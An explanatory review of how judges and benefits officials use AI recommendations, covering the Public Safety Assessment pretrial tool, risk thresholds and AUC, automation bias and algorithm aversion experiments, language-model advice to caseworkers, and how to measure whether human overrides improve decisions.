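# Human decision-makers and AI recommendations in high-impact government and court decisions

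## How AI advice enters a government or court decision

Courts and government agencies increasingly give computer-generated advice to the people who decide individual cases. A judge setting bail may have a risk score in the file. A benefits caseworker may open a claim that software has marked as possible fraud. A judge writing a ruling may start from a summary or draft that a language model produced. These outputs are all AI recommendations, because the law leaves the decision to a person who can accept or reject them.

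A high-impact decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Examples include jailing a person before trial, stopping a disability payment, taking a child into care and refusing asylum. The White House budget director has set a similar test for federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), under which AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for such a decision. The people affected can rarely choose a different decision-maker, and someone jailed by mistake may spend weeks in a cell before anyone corrects it.

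### From the police record to the judge

The first court hearing after an arrest in the United States is a good example of how AI advice enters a decision, because the advice is a number and most of the process is public. The defendant has not yet been convicted, and the judge must decide whether to release them until trial and on what conditions. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, report that hundreds of localities in at least 26 states use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for this decision, making it the most widely used pretrial tool. The PSA is a risk assessment instrument, a statistical tool that uses facts about a person to score the chance of future events, in this case a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

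To calculate a defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score, court or jail staff look up the defendant's age, charges, convictions and missed hearings in official databases. They may not use anything the defendant tells them. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports courts using the PSA, sets out the rules, some of which have odd results. A missed hearing counts even if the defendant says they were in hospital that day, or if nobody can show that the summons arrived. Missing a single appointment that covers two separate cases counts as two failures to appear. Staff can pass the defendant's explanation on to the judge, but it doesn't change the score.

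The model itself is a points table, which Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out in full:

| Factor | Points: failure to appear | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
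| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing, longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

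*One point in all, for a conviction of either kind.

A second conversion puts the totals for failure to appear and new arrest on scales from 1 to 6. For a new arrest, no points gives a score of 1, one or two points gives a 2, and so on up to nine or more points, which gives a 6. The violence total produces only a flag, which appears at four or more points. Some of the weights may be surprising. An unproven pending charge adds three points to the new-arrest total, while one or two convictions for violence add only one point in total.

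The weights come from data on about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, which researchers used to build the tool, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review research on AI in judicial decisions in *Man and Machine*, think the researchers used logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how much each fact shifts the odds of an outcome, and rounded the results to whole numbers.

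The Montana Office of the Court Administrator's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026) is a sample of the page a Montana judge receives. Its fictional defendant is 41 and charged with trespass and first-offence theft. He or she has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, an earlier sentence of incarceration and no missed hearings. For failure to appear, the conviction adds one point, which converts to a score of 2. For a new arrest, the conviction adds one point and the sentence adds two, and the total of three converts to a score of 3. There is no violence flag. Beneath the scores, the page gives a 90% likelihood of appearing in court and a 75% likelihood of avoiding a new arrest. Each figure is the rate for everyone with the same score. About a quarter of people who score 3 are arrested again, and the judge cannot tell from the page whether this defendant will be one of them.

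The recommendation comes from a separate grid that local officials write, and the PSA's publisher says the tool itself never makes one. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others choose a release level for each pair of scores, taking into account how much supervision the area can afford. Defendants with identical facts, points and scores can therefore get different recommendations because local policies differ. Montana Office of the Court Administrator's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) puts the specimen defendant at Level 1, which means court reminders and basic conditions such as not leaving the state without permission. City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores at Risk Level 2, which means a monthly phone call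 and monthly checks for new arrests. The difference is larger at higher scores. A defendant with a 4 for failure to appear and a 6 for new arrest gets release with check-ins at least twice a month in Montana, but a detention hearing in New Orleans.

Montana's grid also has rules that don't depend on the scores. Anyone facing a charge of assaulting a partner, or a second drink-driving charge, starts at Level 2 or higher. The reason for such rules is that a person with a clean record can score very low on the PSA even when charged with extreme violence.

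The judge then makes the decision. Montana law provides that courts "may use" a validated tool, as the Montana Office of the Court Administrator explains, and the judge can depart from the grid when the circumstances call for it, which is called an override. The judge also hears the lawyers, and may know about the defendant's job, housing or family. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the influences that reach the judge but not the formula into relevant facts and noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. It is hard to establish empirically which of the two has more influence.

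The judge then gives reasons, and the decision may go to review or appeal. If the order merely repeats the level from the grid, neither the defence nor a reviewing court can tell whether the judge weighed the hospital story or never heard it. A defence lawyer can at least check the scores, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) requires every report to show the result for each of the nine factors. The lawyer can spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else, or a missed hearing that should not count because the defendant was in custody. Challenging the weights, or the policy in the grid, takes much more work.

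### Where to put the threshold

A judge either releases a defendant or does not, so at some point a probability has to become a yes or a no. The cut-off is called the threshold, and any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), who ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Wisconsin, define both for bail in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A false positive is a defendant who had to post cash bail but would not have committed a new offence if released without it. A false negative is a defendant whom the judge released without cash bail and whom police then arrested again.

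Real numbers show how one mistake trades against the other. Zottola and colleagues examined 4,570 cases in Pennington County in which the defendant went free on a promise to return, and published the rearrest rate at each score. For 1,000 such cases, their rates imply the following:

| Arrest scores treated as high risk | Marked high risk | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 173 | 87 | 286 |
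| 5 and 6 | 352 | 179 | 198 |
| 4 to 6 | 592 | 324 | 104 |
| 3 to 6 | 764 | 443 | 51 |

The counts are rough because the county recorded only the first failure in each case, so it missed any arrest that followed a missed hearing. But better data would not show which row is right.

The risk threshold for restricting a defendant depends on how the harm of a needless restriction compares with the harm of an arrest. Suppose that restricting a defendant would prevent the arrest. Call the harm of a needless restriction *a*, the harm of an unprevented arrest *b*, and the chance of arrest *p*. Restriction does less expected harm than release when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. Even among Pennington defendants with a score of 6, the rearrest rate was 49.7%, so the county would restrict nobody.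 If an arrest is three times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold falls to 25%. With the same tool and data, everyone with a score of 2 or more now exceeds the threshold, though those with a score of 2 only just do. Statistics can estimate *p*, but somebody has to choose *a* and *b*, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the threshold as a normative choice.

### Base rates and the AUC

The accuracy of the scores, measured as the share of predictions that come true, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole group. Jones (2022), in *Montana Pretrial Analyses*, found that 27% of people released in five Montana counties had a new arrest before their case ended, but only 8% had one for a violent offence. A rule that predicted no violent arrest for anyone would have been right 92% of the time without helping the judge distinguish higher-risk people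 from lower-risk ones.

Flags are also less reliable when the event they predict is rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 released people will later be arrested for a violent crime, and a flag marks half of those 80 and 15% of the other 920. It marks 40 people correctly and 138 incorrectly. Fewer than one flag in four is correct, though the flag is much better than chance.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who had a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen released defendant who did not, counting a tie as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

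Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The figures come from *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 11 studies. A tool with an AUC in that range ranks such a pair the wrong way round between 27% and 36% of the time. Researchers in this field rate any AUC above 0.70 as "excellent", which seems generous. Pennington County's rates give an AUC of about 0.63 for the arrest score, which is "fair" on the same scale.

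An AUC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't show whether three-quarters of people with a "75%" score actually stay arrest-free. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report this property, called calibration. A good AUC in one place also doesn't guarantee that a tool will work in another. In Pennington County, the score for failure to appear worked as intended for white defendants. Of those with a score of 1, 84% came to all their hearings, compared with 53% of those with a 6. Among Native American defendants, attendance rose with the risk score, from 43% to 60%. Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using that score to set release conditions.

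### Scores, flags and generated text

A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, so nobody at the hearing can check it. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody will ever find out whether the prediction was right, because a person in jail cannot skip a hearing. By contrast, when software flags a benefits claim as likely fraud or proposes that the agency deny it, most of the relevant facts already exist. A caseworker with enough time and access to the file can find out whether the claimant reported their income.

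The newest form of advice is text generated by a language model, which can summarise a case file, answer a legal question or draft a decision. This text provides no single number to compare with an outcome and no threshold to adjust, and even experts may disagree about whether a draft judgment is correct. Invented citations are fairly easy to catch, but omissions from a summary are harder because the reader can find them only by going through the full case file.

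Systems also differ in how much of the decision they make. The PSA's scores inform the judge, the level from the grid is a recommendation, and a system that suspends a payment with no official involved makes the decision itself. These differences are less clear in practice. Montana's page prints the level from the grid under the heading "Presumptive Release Conditions", so a judge has to find a reason to choose something else but can accept the level just by signing. When a fraud filter passes over a claim, an official may never look at it, which has the effect of a decision even though nobody made one. Vought counts such cases, including AI that "silently declines to take an action", among the risks agencies must manage.

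The technology behind the advice also varies widely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that most risk tools now in use are simple statistical formulas. The only criminal justice tool they found in use that runs on more advanced machine learning belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board. A more complex model may add little when there are only a few inputs, such as age and criminal record. Generated advice comes from large language models, which are far more capable and can read a long case file and write a fluent draft judgment. Evidence about how judges treat the PSA, whose scores a defence lawyer could recalculate by hand, may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat persuasive prose from a system whose workings nobody in the courtroom can retrace.

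## Why people follow or reject machine advice

A judge who agrees with a risk score may have deferred to it, or may have read the file and reached the same view, which should happen often if the tool is good. Deference does harm when the advice is wrong and other available evidence shows it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to the machine anyway, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a caseworker stops a disability payment because software flagged the claim, even though the payslips in the file match what the claimant reported. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker approves a claim that contains an obvious mistake.

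### The flight simulator

The idea of automation bias grew out of research on aircraft cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed a message when one of these events occurred and recommended which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

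The aid displayed nothing for six of the 100 events, and for another six it displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six and only one followed none, although the correct readings were on the same screen the whole time.

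In the 1999 article, students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it. The article's summary states that people without the aid outperformed people with it, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong. Skitka's figures imply that the aid led to about 11 more correct responses over the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer over the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five, assuming students trusted it as much. This classic demonstration of automation bias is therefore also evidence that an imperfect aid can be worth having, though a better average does little for someone whose case the aid gets wrong.

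Skitka and colleagues did not test a human co-pilot who gave the same wrong instructions, so their results don't show whether the students trusted a machine more than they would have trusted a person. The results also don't show whether a student who pressed the wrong button had looked at the gauge. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the bias weak when a person never checks the other evidence, and strong when the person knows about that evidence but gives it too little weight. Putting the payslips next to the software's flag may therefore help a caseworker who would not have opened the file, but not one who has read the payslips and still believes the software.

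### Why people lean on a system

Workload is one reason people follow machine advice without checking it carefully. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A caseworker with a long queue is in a similar position, because every minute spent checking a recommendation delays somebody else's claim.

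A long run of correct outputs makes checking feel pointless. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, someone who carefully checks 50 recommendations will find one mistake on average. It's reasonable to check less after a few weeks, but doing so leaves the person less prepared to catch an error. Trust in the machine's accuracy can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice. The students in the flight task obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they thought it was right about 81% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time.

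Following machine advice also spreads responsibility for a decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose experiments appear below, discuss a "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible because the machine seems to be in charge. Fear of blame also encourages officials to follow the advice. If the decision turns out to be wrong, an official who followed a high risk score can point to it, while one who overrode it has to explain the override alone.

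Procedure can add to this pressure. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) notes that when an official changes RisCanvi's estimate, a different person must validate the change. It also cites a figure that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. They may fear blame, dislike the extra paperwork, or mostly think the estimates are right. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show how often officials had good evidence against the estimate.

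Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault in the user, when several mechanisms can produce the same mistake and training addresses only some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that, with newer AI tools, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A percentage measured in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another.

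### Aversion and appreciation

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 article. Their participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

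Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Laypeople gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two results are partly compatible, because appreciation appeared when people had not just seen the algorithm fail and the alternative was somebody else's opinion. It weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

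Judges are more like those professionals than like the laypeople, because they have experience and already have a view of the defendant. They also see only some of a tool's errors. If a defendant with a low score goes free and police rearrest them, the judge may well hear about it, but nobody ever finds out that a detention was needless. Dietvorst and colleagues' result suggests that this could make judges wary of low scores while they continue to trust high ones, though the study's participants were not judges.

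Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. The judge then sees a tool's estimate of 70% and settles on 60%. The judge has moved 30 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who moves halfway scores 0.5, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. A negative number means the person moved away from the advice.

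The measure shows how much the advice influenced the judge, but not whether it improved the judgment. If the true chance was 70%, the judge in the example improved the estimate and should have moved further, but if it was 30%, the advice made a correct estimate wrong. The weight alone therefore can't establish automation bias when it is high or algorithm aversion when it is low. The calculation also needs a first estimate, which courts rarely have. A judge who sees the score before forming a view has nothing to compare the final decision with, and may not know how much the score mattered.

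### Three experiments in the Netherlands

An experiment must include both algorithmic and human expert advice to show whether people defer to algorithms in particular or to expert advice of any kind. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments that did this. Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch high school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so participants had to choose whose contract to end. The first two experiments used members of the public, which suits the scenario because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

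Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score out of ten that predicted the teacher's future performance. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the negative evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted participants as following the advice if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

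| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

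These results count against the idea that people defer to a machine just because it is a machine, but they don't show that the participants decided well. The task had no right answer, and anyone who believed the 95% figure had a strong reason to follow the score. The roughly nine in ten participants who didn't follow it may have been too sceptical. But they were sceptical of the number rather than of algorithms, since the public treated the consultants' score the same way.

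The task also left out most of the conditions that produce automation bias in a cockpit. Participants made one decision, with nothing else competing for their attention, and had never seen the algorithm get anything right. The contrary evidence was hard to miss because it was in the same small table as the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves think pilots defer more because they have long experience with reliable automation, and they warn that officials may do the same as they get used to AI.

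### Advice that fits a stereotype

In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype or prior belief about the person it concerns. They gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This part of the analysis covered only the 792 members of the public and 1,203 civil servants who were of Dutch descent.

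| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Public, all | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, all | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Members of the public were more likely to dismiss a teacher with the same low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence of selective adherence to advice from both the algorithm and the human consultants. The evidence is fairly thin. The comparison is between about 35 people out of 409 and 47 out of 383, and the difference is statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Nearly all of the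 difference comes from people who saw the consultants' score. Among those who saw the algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point.

That doesn't mean algorithms reduce discrimination, because the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance and the experiment was too small to settle the matter. But the result doesn't support the authors' prediction that an algorithm's apparent neutrality would make people more willing to act on a prejudice. Experiments by Green and Chen, discussed by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc and also by Agudo and colleagues, give somewhat stronger grounds for concern about algorithms. In those experiments, laypeople followed a criminal risk score more closely when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one.

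The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider several possible reasons, including that professional training made the officials less prejudiced, but they doubt this one because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. The civil servants might also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly because the invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government.

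The researchers' preferred explanation is the timing of the survey. It went out weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of government use of algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% the consultants', a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the explanation, at least for the distrust of algorithms, but doesn't prove it. Officials who follow the news about algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal. The result is good evidence about Dutch officials in February 2021, but it is unknown whether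 their caution lasted.

### Wrong advice before or after a judgment

People who see a number early tend to stay close to it, even when they know it is unreliable. Psychologists call this anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in professional judges. Agudo and colleagues tested whether AI advice works as an anchor, and whether people resist wrong advice better if they commit to their own view first.

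In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain each judged three criminal cases using seven witness statements per case. In each case, five statements pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence and two were more ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment before seeing the rating.

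Seeing the AI's rating before making a judgment pulled people towards the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the rating. In the two cases where the AI was right, 35% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the rating.

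More worryingly, judging first protected people only until they saw the wrong rating. Once they saw it and had to confirm or change it, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong rating, and a researcher who counted those alone would report very little automation bias. But 67 others, by subtraction, chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the correct one. They seem to have noticed that the AI's rating conflicted with the evidence and compromised. A medium rating is a serious mistake for a defendant whose witnesses all point to innocence, even though it may sound cautious. Similarly, a judge who doubts a high score in a bail recommendation could order weekly check-ins as a compromise instead of ordinary release.

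Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger version with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and no ambiguous statements. Participants rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, those who judged first gave an average rating of 18, and those who had already seen the AI's advice gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Seeing the wrong advice first shifted ratings by about ten points, though on average not far enough to reverse the verdict. Seeing correct advice first made no significant difference.

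Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice hurts more than correct advice helps. That may be partly because their cases were so easy. People who already rate an obviously innocent defendant at 19 out of 100 have much more room to get worse than to improve. In a hard case, correct advice might help much more. The participants were also laypeople with no stake in the outcome. The study did not include a human adviser, so a mistaken colleague might have swayed them just as much.

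### Caseworkers and language models

Most of this research used scores, labels or warning messages. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and described the research on modern AI workplaces as limited. In one of the most useful newer experiments, *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers advise benefits applicants and do not decide claims, but they work with the same rules as the officials who do.

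Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether an elderly client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across caseworkers.

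Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was right 53% to 73% of the time got 57%, and those with one that was right 80% to 93% of the time got 73%. Those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got only 76%, although copying its answers would have given them at least 96%. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau".

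The same caseworkers also relied on the chatbot too much. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds compared with no suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly, though this was far better than the control group's 22%. They gave up knowledge they probably had on the easy questions and kept their own bad guesses on the hard ones. Telling them to trust the chatbot more would have fixed the second problem but worsened the first, because they lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Over a third of them failed an attention check, but the researchers kept their answers on the grounds that real caseworkers are distracted too.

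Experiments outside government also show people rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer only 64% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the American law school entrance exam and a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, less than the 60% they would have scored by copying them. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%, but still caught fewer than half of the model's errors.

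A language model persuades people more when it is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants discussed two-option questions with a model and could then change their answers. Correct answers moved them about twice as far as wrong ones, on a logarithmic scale of odds. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% to 82% confidence in a correct answer, or 69% in a wrong one. Participants improved from 55% to 71% correct, but the model alone scored 75%. As far as the researchers could tell, wrong answers were no more persuasive when the model gave arguments for them.

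Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, came closer to real decisions by testing a language model with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official must ask one or both of them further questions. The model suggested topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift, and then drafted questions that the official could edit, delete or add to. The researchers randomly assigned officials to work on real past claims with or without the model, and quality reviewers assessed the results.

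In a trial by Magesh and colleagues, officials rated the model highly, and the questions they produced with it were substantially better than those in the agency's old files. But officials who worked without it in the same trial did just as well and took no longer. If the researchers had relied on the officials' opinions, or on the comparison with the old files, they would have concluded that the model helped. The model may also have made different officials' work more alike, which could mean greater consistency or that everyone was starting from the same draft.

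Enthusiasm may not last. The chatbot that inspired the Los Angeles experiment also had a 14-week trial in caseworkers' ordinary work, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that they tended to use it less over time.

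## How to tell whether human review improves decisions

Officials' praise for a tool, or their decision to stop using it, doesn't show whether it improves their decisions. Finding out whether an official's involvement helps requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and more than one such comparison is possible.

### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided person, and what happens when a person uses it as advice. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An AUC of 0.70 shows that a bail tool ranks defendants better than chance, but a judge might rank them just as well. A tool that predicts better than the judge may still have no effect on decisions if the judge ignores it.

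*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues showing that the effect of human review can differ greatly between tasks, even when the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy are the same.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
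| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people did much better with the AI's help than alone, but they would have done better still by copying all of its answers. On the birds, people working with the AI did better than either the AI or people working alone. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the AI's accuracy, which was 73% on both tasks.

### What overrides do to accuracy

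Take a yes-or-no decision with a right answer, such as whether a claimant qualified for a payment. Let *a* now stand for the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation is right, *r* for the share in which the official overrides it, and *q* for the share of those overrides in which the AI was wrong. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overriding a right one always gives a wrong answer. Corrections therefore add *rq* to the accuracy, and spoiled answers subtract *r*(1 − *q*):

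accuracy after review = *a* + *rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1)

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims, and an AI makes the right recommendation on 800 of them. An official overrides 300 of the recommendations, of which 120 (40%) were wrong. The overrides correct those 120 errors but also replace 180 right recommendations with wrong decisions. That leaves 740 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

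The official in this example is fairly good at finding errors. The AI was wrong in 40% of the 300 recommendations the official overrode, compared with the 20% expected from overriding at random, and these overrides caught 60% of all the AI's errors. The agency could truthfully announce that its reviewers catch most of the AI's mistakes. But overrides raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than half of them, so the review makes the agency's decisions less accurate overall.

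The same override rate can go with very different results:

| AI's accuracy | Override rate | Overrides in which the AI was wrong | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 40% | 74% |
| 80% | 30% | 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 2% | 50% | 80% |
| 98% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The override rate alone doesn't show whether human review improves decisions. An official who overrides 2% of recommendations may be catching every error or missing nearly all of them. The rate is more informative when the AI's accuracy is known. An official can't correct more errors than the AI makes, so if the override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate, most overrides must replace correct recommendations, and accuracy falls. That limit is 40% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 4% for one that is right 98% of the time.

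The formula compares reviewed decisions with following the AI every time, and does not account for how well the official would have done alone. If the official would have got 65% of the claims right without the AI, 74% is an improvement, even though it is worse than the AI's 80%. The formula also works only when there are exactly two possible answers. With more options, an official can replace one wrong answer with another, like the participants in the Spanish experiment who responded to a wrong rating by choosing "medium".

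### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but one kind may do more harm than the other, as with the bail threshold. An evaluation can account for this by counting a crime after release as one unit of harm and a needless detention as *k* units.

If the AI recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, a correct override avoids *k* units of harm and a mistaken one causes one unit. Such overrides reduce harm on average when *qk* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If the AI recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, a correct override avoids one unit and a mistaken one causes *k*, so *q* has to be greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The break-even point moves in opposite directions for the two kinds of override:

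| Harm of a needless detention, compared with a crime after release | Break-even *q* for overriding towards release | Break-even *q* for overriding towards detention |
|---|---|---|
| One-third as bad | 75% | 25% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 50% |
| Three times as bad | 25% | 75% |

In the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 40% of the 300 cases where the judge overrode it. Accuracy is 74% whether those overrides released or detained people, but the harm differs if a crime counts as one unit and a needless detention as three. If every override released somebody, the judge avoided 120 needless detentions (360 units) and allowed 180 crimes (180 units), for a net gain of 180 units. If every override detained somebody, the judge prevented 120 crimes (120 units) but caused 180 needless detentions (540 units), for a net loss of 420 units.

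Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated a similar break-even point from their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's unaided decisions were better than automatically following the PSA if needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a new arrest. At lower ratios, the data did not clearly favour either.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Calculating *q* requires knowing when the AI was wrong, but court records show the outcome only for defendants who were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which cases have a known outcome. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the decision system that researchers are trying to improve.

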